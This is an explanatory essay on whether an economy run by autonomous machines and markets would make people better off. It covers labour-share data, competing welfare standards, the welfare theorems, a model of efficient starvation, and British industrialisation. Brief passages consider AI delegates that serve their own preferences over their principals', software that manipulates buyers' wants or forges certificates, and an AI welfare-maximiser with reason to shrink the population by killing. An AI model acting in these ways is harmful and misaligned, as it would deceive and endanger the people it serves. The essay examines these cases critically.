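# Whether economies driven by autonomous markets and technology can make people better off

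## The question and the standards for answering it

An autonomous economy is one in which machines do most of the work and make most of the business decisions. None exists yet, but economists have modelled one, philosophers and bloggers have described several, and at least one movement wants to bring it about sooner. They disagree about whether it would make people better off, partly because they disagree about facts concerning growth, wages and power, and partly because they have different standards for what counts as better, which they often leave unstated.

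The United States shows a mild version of the pattern in which output grows while people's part in it shrinks. Preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) show that in the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming raised their output at an annual rate of 3.7%, while hours worked rose by 0.1%. Workers received 53.0% of the value of that output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

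AI explains little of that long fall. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) lists weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalisation as the structural causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Over the past year, the average worker's hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, while workers received a smaller share of a larger total. An autonomous economy would reduce that share much further, possibly until almost no income comes from work.

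Asking whether an economy driven by autonomous markets and technology would be good combines three questions. The first is whether people would be better off. The second is whether anyone would be, including machines, which might come to have welfare of their own, meaning that their lives could go well or badly for them. The third is whether the outcome could be good without being good for anybody. Some people think that a universe with more knowledge or beauty in it is better even if nobody is there to enjoy it. If factories went on building factories after the last human had died, people would be no better off, but someone would be if the machines enjoyed their existence. If the machines felt nothing and wanted nothing, the outcome could be good only if something other than welfare had value.

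### What the labour share measures, and what GDP leaves out

National income is divided between the labour share, which goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of productive assets (land, buildings, machines, software) as profit, interest and rent. Statisticians draw the line between the two in different places, so levels from different series can't be compared directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers nonfarm business, about 76% of the American economy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Its starting value is higher than any in the series that Phillips describes, but both series show a decline.

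Pay can rise while the labour share falls. The share equals the wage times the amount of labour, divided by output, so with a fixed amount of labour it falls whenever output grows faster than the wage. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows this in a model where firms combine AI with human labour. At the model's baseline settings, 10% more AI raises output by about 1.38% and the wage by about 0.35%, so the labour share drops by about 1.0%. The results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. More AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity is above about 3.03. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output.

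*Resolving the automation paradox* makes a stronger claim. In a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, wages are highest at one particular labour share, which depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage, and the paper estimates that further automation would do so. It also allows that wages could fall in some sectors and inequality could rise. Past experience at least fits the general pattern. McGeever cites figures from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, showing that American productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by 33%.

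*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an extreme case in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, labour's share of income converges to zero, and the wage converges to the cost of the computing power that could reproduce the worker's output. Fortune's (2026) account of the paper describes wages as decoupled from growth and capped at a low level in the long run. Even a labour share near zero does not measure living standards, because people who own shares in the machines receive capital income, and people who own nothing might receive transfers.

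Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, is no better a guide. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official American estimates of national income, warned Congress in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from them (cited in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*). GDP's most obvious omission is how income is distributed. In remarks published by the Daily Tribune as *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called GDP "indifferent to whether income goes to billionaires or to the poor". He added that it counts deforestation and overfishing as output and overlooks activities that sustain life.

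Economists have tried to find conditions under which a rise in national income shows a rise in welfare, but those conditions are severe. The most conspicuous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, is that income is already distributed in the best way for society. Without this condition, higher income does not even show that society could now make everyone better off. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts Paul Samuelson's 1950 proof that a rise in the total value of goods does not establish that redistribution could now achieve more for everyone than it could before.

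GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so an autonomous economy that put nearly all its output into building more machines, and very little into anything people eat, wear or enjoy, would record rapid growth. In May 2026, a UN expert group proposed supplementing GDP with a dashboard of 31 other indicators, including health, security, wealth concentration and self-reported well-being, according to The Tribune's *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP*. A dashboard gives more information, but people still need a standard for deciding what to conclude when the indicators point in different directions.

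### One owner and nine workers

In a hypothetical economy that makes a single good, one person owns the productive assets and has an income of 100, while nine others work for wages of 10 each. Then machines arrive that can do most of what the workers did. The owner's income rises to 1,000 and each worker's falls to 5. Total income goes from 190 to 1,045, a 5.5-fold increase, and the labour share drops from 47% to 4%.

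A **Pareto improvement** is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. The arrival of the machines is not one, because nine people lose. The standard has wide support among economists because few people object to a change that harms nobody, but it seldom settles anything because most policies hurt some group. A state is **Pareto efficient** if no further Pareto improvement is possible. This is a very weak standard. The new economy meets it if nothing is wasted, since the workers can gain only at the owner's expense, and the same would be true if the owner kept all 1,045 and the workers starved.

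Economists can use the **Kaldor-Hicks test** to judge a change that makes some people worse off. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a version in 1939. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It passes Hicks's version if the losers could not have paid the winners enough to give the change up. The machines pass both versions. The owner could hand over 45, restore all nine workers to 10, and keep 955. The workers had only 90 between them, so they could not have paid the owner the 900 needed to give up the machines.

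This compensation is hypothetical. Kaldor thought that whether to pay it was a political question that an economist, as an economist, could hardly settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the winners do pay, everyone gains and the Pareto standard would have been enough to justify the change. If they don't pay, the losers are still worse off, and knowing that someone could have compensated them is "a meager consolation". The test also favours the rich, because they can easily afford to outbid the people they harm.

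The test can also contradict itself. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can approve a move from one situation to another and then approve the move back. His example needs two goods, with the total of one rising and the total of the other falling. After the move, the winner could fully compensate the loser by sharing out the goods differently, but if the move were then reversed, the original loser would gain and could compensate the other person in the same way. This can't happen in the example above, which has only one good. In a real autonomous economy, the prices of machine-made goods would probably fall a long way relative to the price of land or of a nurse's time, and such changes in relative prices make these reversals possible.

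If the owner actually pays 45, the result is a Pareto improvement, and if the owner pays a little more, all ten people gain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives a similar result for two kinds of worker. AI raises the wages of workers whose skills complement it and cuts the wages of those it can replace. Because total output grows, a tax on the first group and a subsidy to the second can leave both better off. The paper finds a range of policies that would achieve this. In the example, too, any transfer between 45 and 900 leaves nobody worse off than before. The Pareto standard doesn't rank these transfers or give the owner a reason to make one.

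A **utilitarian sum** adds up everyone's welfare and ranks outcomes by the total. It is one kind of social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's welfare into a single ranking of outcomes. Utilitarians assume diminishing returns to income, because an extra coin means more to a poor person than to a rich one. They commonly measure welfare as the natural logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. The owner's tenfold rise then adds ln 10, or 2.30. Each worker's halving subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, and nine of them subtract 6.24, so the sum falls by about 3.9. To make up for the workers' losses, the owner's income would have to reach 51,200. With the 45 transfer, the sum rises by 2.3 instead.

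That verdict depends on the logarithm, which is an assumption about how quickly extra money stops mattering. If welfare instead grows with the square root of income, so that returns diminish more slowly, the owner gains 21.6, the workers lose 8.3 between them, and the machines pass without any transfer. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law notes that nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure one person's utility, let alone compare two people's. Most twentieth-century economists gave up the utilitarian sum for that reason. They fell back on the Pareto criterion, which rarely applies, and on compensation tests, which weigh gains and losses in money and so treat a given sum as worth the same to everyone.

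**Priority to the worst off** can be more or less strict. Under the strictest rule, maximin, only the position of the worst-off person counts. That person had 10 and now has 5, so the machines fail this test however rich the owner gets. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties: if the worst-off are equally well off in both outcomes, the next worst-off are compared, and so on. The exact transfer of 45 returns the workers to 10, so the outcome is no better or worse than the original under maximin, but it is better under leximin because the owner has gained. Maximin entered economics through the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied his own principle to what he called primary goods, such as income and liberties, rather than to utility.

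Derek Parfit, another philosopher, proposed a less strict rule in 1995. On his priority view, a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, but gains to the rich still count. If welfare is measured by the logarithm of income, this view strengthens the case against the machines, because all the losers are worse off than the winner. Even someone who measures welfare by the square root of income, which favors the change, may reject it by giving enough extra weight to the workers' losses.

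### What people can do, and what they control

Each of those standards measures how well a person lives by income or some function of it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected this approach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* traces his view to criticisms of both utilitarianism and "resourcism", the practice of judging lives by the resources people hold. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, define **capabilities** as the things people can do and be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting an education, marrying and travelling. A **functioning** is a capability that someone has put to use. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

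People with equal incomes can have unequal capabilities because they differ in health, family duties and where they live. Reported satisfaction can also mislead, because people in deprivation tend to lower their expectations to cope, as Sen documented. If the nine workers said in a survey ten years later that they were content on 5, a standard based on reported satisfaction would show no harm, but one based on capabilities would still count whatever they could no longer do.

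How the workers fare by this standard depends on more than their income. If a decent diet, a home, medical care and schooling cost 4 in total, the workers can still afford these essentials but lose much of their freedom to do anything beyond them. If the essentials cost 7, the workers lose some of those too. The answer also depends on public services and on the workers' chances of doing work that other people need, which some of them may have valued apart from the wage. A transfer replaces the lost wage but doesn't restore those chances. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose which capabilities matter and how to trade one against another, and the result is no longer a single number like 3.9.

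**Control over one's own life** overlaps with capability but should be considered separately. A person has it to the extent that the main features of her life depend on her own choices and not on the decisions of someone more powerful. Before the machines came, the owner needed the nine workers, and they could refuse to work. Suppose that after the machines come, the owner transfers a total of 46 to the workers, so that each has slightly more than 10. Everyone has gained by the income measures. But about half of each worker's income is now a payment that the owner, or a government the owner influences, could stop, and refusing to work would no longer give the workers much leverage.

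Dependence on transfers may not matter for its own sake. Pensioners live on transfers, and few people think their lives are worse for it. But pensioners have votes and legal claims, and younger voters expect to need the same claims later. If such protections hold in an autonomous economy, dependence may do people little harm. If they do not, people who lose control could also lose their income, since the transfers would last only as long as those with the power to end them chose to continue them. In either case, measuring incomes on the day of the first payment would not capture this loss of control.

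### Whose welfare counts

The ten people in the example exist both before and after the change, but an autonomous economy might also alter how many beings exist. On the **total view**, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare in total, no matter who has it or how many share it. On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome can be better only if it is better for particular people, so adding new people, even happy ones, does not improve it.

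Adding new beings to the sum requires a zero point, the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. On the logarithmic scale, zero falls at an income of 1. Suppose the new economy contains a thousand machines with lives worth 0.01 each, about the welfare of a person with an income of 1.01. They add 10 to the sum, which turns the humans' loss of 3.9 into a net gain of about 6.1, so on the total view the new economy is now better. Just 394 such machines would be enough to reverse the verdict. On a person-affecting view, the machines' arrival does not change the verdict, because the same nine people have still lost half their income.

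Many people find the total view hard to accept because it implies that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any loss to people who were doing well. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. On a simple person-affecting view, new lives never make an outcome better or worse, so creating a million machines in constant misery is no worse than creating none. Most defenders of a person-affecting view add an exception for miserable lives, and then have to explain why they don't add one for happy lives.

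Ranking outcomes by average welfare is a third option, but a poor one for this purpose. In the example, the thousand machines would lower the new economy's average from 2.1 to 0.03, although their existence takes nothing from anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and catastrophic risk from advanced AI, notes that an AI that maximised average welfare would have a reason to keep the population small, by birth control or by killing. The study places such rules in one family, in which they differ by their aversion to inequality and the weight they give to population size. People would choose different settings for these, so even an AI with human well-being as its goal would use settings that some people reject.

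The machine case depends on whether machines can have welfare at all, which nobody knows. If welfare consists of conscious experience, a machine that feels nothing has none, however capable it is. If it consists of getting what one wants, a system with stable preferences might have welfare without feeling anything. Software copies of human brains perhaps have the strongest claim to welfare of any machine successor. Whether machine welfare is positive or negative matters as much as its size, since a thousand machine lives worth −0.01 each would increase the loss from 3.9 to 13.9.

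Even counting advanced AI systems could be difficult. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that they may hold several sets of preferences at once, switch between them, rewrite parts of themselves, or duplicate and delete themselves. If one machine copies itself 999 times, the result could count as one subject with a life worth 0.01 or as a thousand of them, and on the total view this determines whether the example is a net gain or a net loss.

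### Better than what?

"Better off" means better off than in some other situation, called the baseline. The verdicts so far use the economy just before the machines came as the baseline, which suits a historical question, such as whether workers lived better after a technology spread. A decision about what to do next needs a different baseline, the future without the change, because nobody can choose to keep things as they are. Without the machines, wages might have grown anyway, or they might have fallen if, for example, trade had collapsed or the soil had worn out.

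Throughout the table, the owner gets 1,000, each worker gets 5 and there is no transfer. The table varies only the incomes people would otherwise have had.

| | Same as today: owner 100, workers 10 | Decline: owner 100, workers 4 | Growth: owner 150, workers 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto improvement? | No | Yes | No |
| Transfer that would restore the workers | 45 | None | 63 |
| Change in the sum of log incomes | −3.9 | +4.3 | −6.0 |
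| Worst-off person | Loses | Gains | Loses |

Automation passes the Kaldor-Hicks test in all three columns. Whether it meets the other standards depends on the baseline, so two people who agree on every value and every fact about the machines can still disagree because one imagines decline without them and the other imagines growth. Arguments that automation is inevitable often rely on changing the baseline. If the machines will come whatever anyone does, a future without them is impossible, and we can only compare different ways of introducing them.

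Judging capabilities and control requires the same care, because one can improve while the other gets worse. A worker might eat slightly better in the machine economy than in the declining one, but lose the bargaining power she would otherwise have kept.

The person-affecting view is hard to apply over a century, whichever baseline is used. A different economy changes where people live and whom they meet, and therefore who is born. After a few generations, the two futures would have almost no individuals in common, so hardly anyone could be better or worse off in one than in the other. One could instead compare whoever exists in each future, such as the worst-off in one with the worst-off in the other, but that comparison is no longer about particular people. The view gives its clearest answers about how people alive today will fare over the next few decades, because they exist in both futures.

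## What economic theory promises about markets, and to whom

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that a person who seeks only his own gain is "led by an invisible hand" to serve the common good. Economists took more than 150 years to turn this into a theorem. The New Palgrave's *Welfare Economics* (1987) credits Abba Lerner, Oskar Lange and Kenneth Arrow, whose versions appeared between 1934 and 1951. Smith's common good was the total value of what a country produces, whereas the theorem concerns Pareto efficiency, a very weak standard that the owner-and-workers economy meets even if the workers starve.

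The **first fundamental theorem of welfare economics** is that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, each person buys the best bundle of goods she can afford at the going prices, each firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply meets demand for every good. The theorem is significant because most ways of running an economy waste something. If people made production and consumption decisions by throwing darts at a board, their chance of hitting an efficient outcome would be zero, according to The New Palgrave.

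### The proof and its conditions

The proof adds up what things cost. *First Welfare Theorem* (2018), a University of Pittsburgh lecture, gives it in general form. Let p be the list of equilibrium prices, so p·x is the cost of a bundle x. Person i starts with an endowment ωᵢ, which includes her labour and any land. Firm j has a production plan yⱼ, with outputs positive and inputs negative, so p·yⱼ is its profit. All profits go to people as shareholders.

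Suppose another feasible allocation, with bundles x′ and production plans y′, would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who is better off must be getting a bundle that costs more than her income. Otherwise she would have bought it already.
2. Anyone who is equally well off must be getting a bundle that costs at least her income. If it cost less, she could have bought it and spent the change on something slightly better.
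3. Added up over everyone, the new bundles therefore cost more than total income, which is the value of all endowments plus all profits: p·Σx′ᵢ > p·Σωᵢ + Σp·yⱼ.
4. The firms were already making as much profit as they could at these prices, so the plans y′ earn no more than the plans y. Hence p·Σx′ᵢ > p·Σωᵢ + Σp·y′ⱼ.
5. But people can't consume more than the economy starts with and produces, so the new bundles can't cost more than the endowments and the new output together. This contradicts step 4, so no such allocation exists.

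The argument is valid only if everything people care about has a price, including goods for future delivery and goods whose delivery depends on some event. Economists call this condition **complete markets**. It fails if, for example, a young accountant wants to buy insurance that would pay her an income in twenty years if software has replaced her by then, but no one sells it. The argument also requires **price-taking**, meaning that no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices. Monopolies and cartels violate this condition, as does pricing software that learns to keep prices high.

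The theorem also requires that there are no **unpriced side effects**, which economists call externalities. The Pittsburgh lecture gives an example with two people, A and B, and two goods. Each person starts with one unit of each good, and each one's welfare is the product of the two amounts, except that A also loses one point for every unit of the first good that B consumes. At equal prices neither wants to trade, and A's welfare is 1 − 1 = 0. If B gave A a quarter of a unit of the first good in return for a third of a unit of the second, B's welfare would stay at 1 and A's would rise to 1/12. This trade doesn't happen in the market because B pays nothing for the harm. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such harms at their cost to others. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that clear legal rights would let the two sides bargain to an efficient outcome, if bargaining were free.

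The proof assumes **given preferences**, meaning that what people want is fixed. Critics of the market deny this condition more often than any other. If a seller can change what a buyer wants, step 1 shows only that she bought the best bundle by the standards the seller gave her. Step 2 also requires a minor technical condition, that some small change in what people consume can always make them slightly better off.

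Even when every condition holds, the theorem does not imply that people will be better off than they were before. It guarantees each person only that a competitive market will leave her at least as well off as if she had kept her endowment and traded nothing, since she can always refuse to trade. The nine workers in the earlier example are worse off after the machines arrive, but they still do better by selling their labour for 5 than by not selling it. The guarantee protects a farmer who can feed herself from her own land, but does very little for someone who owns only her capacity to work.

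### The second theorem and the transfers it requires

An economy usually has many Pareto-efficient outcomes, some much fairer than others. The **second fundamental theorem of welfare economics** is that a competitive market can reach almost any of them if the government first makes the right lump-sum transfers. Each person's transfer is the income she would need at the new equilibrium minus the income her endowment and shares would give her there. The transfers add up to zero across the population.

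The second theorem needs stronger conditions than the first. *GE Analysis* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Rome, lists complete markets, price-taking and convexity. Convex preferences mean, roughly, that someone who is indifferent between two bundles of goods likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Convex production rules out large economies of scale. Software fits that condition badly, because the first copy is expensive to write and later copies cost almost nothing.

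A lump-sum transfer is one whose size doesn't depend on anything the person does. If the government takes a flat 46 from the owner in the earlier example, the owner has just as much reason to run the machines as before. If it taxes each machine, the owner may build fewer of them. Real governments rarely use lump-sum taxes on a large scale. To set them, a government would have to know what each person owns and could earn, and it couldn't infer this from behaviour that people can change to lower their bills. Land is a partial exception, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

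Like the Kaldor-Hicks test, the theorem shows only that suitable transfers are possible, not that anyone will make them.

### How an efficient market can let people starve

Suppose an economy has 100 units of land, the people own none of it, and people and machine firms spend the same fraction of their income on renting it. Everyone pays the same rent per unit, so the people's share of the land equals their share of total income. If P is the people's income and M is the machine firms' income, the people get 100 × P / (P + M) units. They need 10 units to grow enough food. If their income stays at 100, they get 10 units when the firms' income is 900, and fewer when it is higher.

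In the table, the fraction of income that goes on land is one half. The people always spend 50, but the rent rises.

| Machine firms' income | Rent per unit | Land the people can rent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 900 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,900 | 10 | 5 |

No one has cut the people's income or cheated them, and machine-made goods may have become very cheap. As long as the firms have human shareholders, the outcome can also be Pareto efficient, because returning any land to the people would make those shareholders worse off.

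People would probably respond before they starved. If they spent their whole income on land while the firms still spent half, the limit would rise from 900 to 1,800. If better farming doubled the yield, they would need only 5 units, and the limit would rise to 1,900 without their spending a larger share of their income on land. Both responses would delay starvation, but neither would prevent it if the firms' income kept growing and the people's didn't. Owning 10 units outright would prevent it, because the people could keep them however high the rent went.

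Standard theory usually avoids this problem by assumption. In 1954, Arrow and Debreu proved that a competitive equilibrium exists under general conditions, but in one of their theorems they assumed that every person starts with some of every good that can be sold. More generally, economists assume that everyone can survive without trading. Since trade can't leave anyone worse off than not trading, everyone survives in the market too. Coles and Hammond (1993) dropped this assumption in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* and asked what would then happen in a perfectly competitive market.

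Their main example is a farming economy in which people differ only in how much land they own. Suppose there are 100 people, each of whom needs 1 unit of food and can supply 2 units of labour, and each unit of food takes 1 unit of land and 1 of labour to grow. With 150 units of land, the economy can produce 150 units of food, 50% more than they need in total, but 40 of the people own no land.

If everyone lived, they would offer 200 units of labour, but the land can use only 150. The surplus would push the wage down to zero, and the landless could not eat. In Coles and Hammond's equilibrium, the wage settles at the level where full-time work buys exactly 1 unit of food, and starvation removes the extra labour. Of the 40 landless people, 25 die and 15 live at subsistence. Those who die have the same skills and needs as those who survive, and only the requirement that markets clear determines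 how many fall into each group. The 60 landowners eat an average of 2.25 units each. In harsher versions of the example, people with small plots also die, after renting out their land for whatever food it will buy.

This outcome is Pareto efficient, since keeping the other 25 alive would take food from the landowners. Coles and Hammond conclude that such starvation isn't a market failure in the normal sense, because every market works perfectly. They also prove that both welfare theorems hold, with small changes, in a general model where some people may not survive. The result is a criticism of the Pareto standard more than a defence of the market. The equilibrium fails every standard that gives weight to the worst off, and any standard based on what people can do and be.

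The example also shows which policies would help. Dividing the land equally would let everyone survive. So would a tax on land rent that paid for an equal grant to everyone, because the grant would give purchasing power to the people who lack it. With the numbers above, a tax of two-thirds would buy each of the 100 people 1 unit of food, and the landowners would still eat about 1.83 units each. A food subsidy would achieve nothing, because producers would raise their price by the full amount of the subsidy and consumers would pay what they paid before. This result depends on land and labour being usable only in fixed proportions.

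The model is static, and Coles and Hammond acknowledge that real famines develop over time and that malnutrition often kills through disease. The model also leaves out machines. But in its farming economy, as in an autonomous one, the people in danger are those who live by selling labour that the economy no longer needs, even though total output could easily support them.

### A version of the theorem for economies with AI participants

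Both theorems assume that the world divides neatly into people, who choose and have welfare, and things, which do neither. Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* restates the first theorem for an economy in which that division no longer holds. The model gives every machine one of four statuses before trade begins:

- A **tool** has no welfare, and technology fixes what it does.
- A **delegate** makes choices on behalf of a principal, as a shopping assistant does, and its own welfare does not count.
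- An **agent** directs its own economic activity, and the model counts its welfare for that reason, even if others dispute the grounds.
- A **welfare subject** counts because it can feel or is conscious, whether or not it makes any economic decisions.

Humans always count, and the Pareto standard applies to humans, agents and welfare subjects alike. Their welfare depends on ordinary goods, rights that affect their autonomy, and the institutions they live under.

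Step 1 of the proof assumes that whoever chooses a bundle also lives with it, which fails when a delegate chooses for someone else, the principal. The gap between them is D = U − W, where U is how highly the delegate rates a bundle and W is how good the bundle is for the principal. If the gap never exceeds some amount in either direction, the principal loses at most twice that amount. For example, a shopping assistant that misjudges every bundle by no more than 3 points could overrate the one it buys by 3 and underrate the best one by 3, leaving its owner at most 6 points worse off. This bound requires U and W to be on the same scale.

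The theorem keeps the classical requirements of price-taking and insatiable wants and adds five more. Someone must settle the status of every machine before trade starts. Every right that matters to autonomy needs a price, an owner or legal protection. Each delegate must either want what its principal wants or face a charge that makes it choose as the principal would. Nobody may manipulate another's beliefs or wants unless they pay for it or rules govern it. Buyers must be able to tell where a product came from, how good it is and who is liable for it. Under these conditions, the budget argument still holds with rights added to the bundles, and the equilibrium is efficient. If every machine is a tool and rights are the same in every alternative, the result is the ordinary first welfare theorem.

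Like the original, the new theorem shows only that a market is efficient if the conditions hold. If one fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. *Post-AGI Economies* leaves three questions for later work: whether such an equilibrium exists, whether a second theorem holds, and what to do when the conditions can't all be met. The new theorem also does no more than the old one for people with nothing to sell, since a market can meet all its conditions and still price them off the land.

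The efficiency the theorem establishes also depends on whose interests count. Suppose the machine firms in the land example have no human owners. If the firms feel and want nothing, giving land back to the people would harm nobody, so the outcome in which people starve is not efficient in any ordinary sense. But if a modeller classes the firms as tools, the theorem assumes that their holdings are the same in every feasible alternative. This excludes outcomes in which the people have more land, even though the firms could manage with less. If the modeller classes them as agents instead, their loss of land counts as a harm, even if it would save people's lives. Treating them as part of ordinary production doesn't help, because the proof then needs someone to receive the profits.

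### Whether the conditions could be met

A legislature could decide the legal status of every machine, which would formally satisfy the first added condition, but the law could still be wrong. If some machines that the law classified as tools could suffer, an outcome could be efficient by the legal definition and terrible for them.

The condition on delegates is hard to meet because the theorem requires a charge that corrects the delegate's choices exactly. Whoever sets the charge must know what is good for the principal in enough detail to spot every mistake, and someone who knew that could have built a faithful delegate instead. *Post-AGI Economies* suggests liability, audits and disclosure of what a delegate's makers trained it to pursue, which would probably narrow the gap. The bound on the principal's loss is more useful in practice, because it shows that a small gap does only limited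 harm.

A different difficulty is that manipulation can change the price a person would put on it. Suppose a company's software persuades a man to want its product, and the company then compensates him for the influence. Before he was persuaded, he might have asked for a large sum, and afterwards he might be grateful and ask for nothing. The theorem provides no way to decide which amount is correct, because it takes the function that measures welfare as given. Regulators could avoid having to find a price by banning certain methods of persuasion, but they would still have to detect their use.

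Verifying that goods are genuine may get harder as AI improves. *Post-AGI Economies* describes a market in which genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price because AI can produce convincing certificates for both. This is a version of George Akerlof's used-car problem, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Better AI could also help detect forgeries, so the outcome depends on whether forgery or detection improves faster.

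One objection is that economists have studied all of these as ordinary market failures for decades. *Post-AGI Economies* accepts this but replies that AI changes their scale, because delegates become cheap and companies can engineer what people want. This seems right, but the paper doesn't test the prediction. The classical conditions don't hold exactly in today's economies either. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that markets with incomplete information are generally not efficient, even by a standard that allows for the limits on what a government can know. So the failure of these conditions doesn't by itself show that an autonomous economy would do worse than today's.

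### Hayek's case for markets that are not perfect

The best-known defence of markets, Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), doesn't rely on the theorem. Hayek noted that economists had fully worked out the conditions for the best use of resources. If someone had all the relevant information about wants and means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". Hayek thought this missed the real problem, because no one has all that information. It is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about particular machines, customers and places.

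Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. In a passage that Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* quotes, Hayek imagines that tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and tin's users buy less or look for a substitute without needing to know which of these happened. Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in Society* describes the result as an order that nobody planned.

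This argument can hold even if every condition in the theorem fails, because it compares markets with the alternatives rather than with perfection. A monopolist's price still carries some information about scarcity. A central planner would need what The New Palgrave calls "superhuman quantities of information" and some way to make people act on it. The record of the command economies in Eastern Europe and China supports Hayek's side. An AI planner might handle far more information than a human ministry could, but it would still have to get that information from people and firms with reasons to hide it. It would also need to know more to plan an economy full of AI firms.

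Hayek explains well how markets coordinate production, and his explanation would apply to machine firms as well as human ones. But a price reflects what buyers can pay as well as what they need. In the land example, the rent rises because someone else has a more profitable use for the land, and the people respond by using less of it. Tin users in Hayek's story respond to a higher price in the same way, but the people in the land example have no substitute for food.

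The argument from dispersed knowledge therefore counts against only some remedies for starvation. Fixing land rent by law would hide how scarce land had become, and machine firms might then waste it. Coles and Hammond's tax on land rent would leave prices free to move, so officials would not need to know how best to use each field. The grant would let everyone bid for food at those prices.

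## Growth and wages in industrialising Britain

Coles and Hammond's landless labourers are hypothetical, but millions of real people in Britain lived by selling their labour as machines spread between about 1780 and 1900. This is the best-documented case of technology and markets developing faster than the protections people had. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and repealed old laws on wages and apprenticeship in 1813 and 1814. Most of the protections that replaced those laws came decades later. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Economic historians still disagree about how far he was right.

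### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices. Between 1780 and 1840, the period the title refers to, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

To build his wage series, Allen divided an existing estimate of manual workers' earnings by the cost of living, then added 14% to include salaried staff and the self-employed. He multiplied the result by the number of people in work to get total pay, and rent per acre by the area of farmland to get total rent. He counted the rest of GDP as profit, so any error in the wage or GDP figures also changes the profit figure. By his estimate, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by 1850,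 while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%.

Allen argues that technology improved faster than the capital needed to use it accumulated. In his model, capital and labour are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810. Each new worker in a growing town needed housing and equipment, and an employer could not make up for a missing loom by hiring more weavers. When technology improved, equipment became scarce relative to what workers could do with it, so its owners earned more and wages stagnated.

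Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about 20% of their profits, so higher profits led to more investment, which rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages began to rise with output.

Allen fitted the model to the division of income in only two years, 1770 and 1860, but it still reproduced the timing of the pause between them. When he removed population growth from the simulation, the pause disappeared, because new capital no longer had to equip a growing workforce.

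David Ricardo had described a related problem in 1821, in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of his *Principles*. In his example, a capitalist's workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year. He keeps £2,000 as profit and spends £13,000 on the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after taking his £2,000 he has only £5,500 left for wages, and many of his workers lose their jobs. Ricardo thought that savings from higher profits could later re-employ some of them. He still opposed restrictions on machinery, because he expected them to drive capital abroad.

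### The dispute over wages

Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, produced the earnings estimates that Allen used. He adjusted them for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of city life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used builders' wages and his own price index, and his series has become the main evidence for a more optimistic view. Allen (2007), in *Pessimism preserved*, replied with a price index that combined the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's. The new index was much closer to Feinstein's.

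Nobody knows exactly how many days people worked, which is a problem for series built from daily wages. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this problem by collecting 6,800 payments to workers hired by the year. They added the value of board and lodging where employers provided it.

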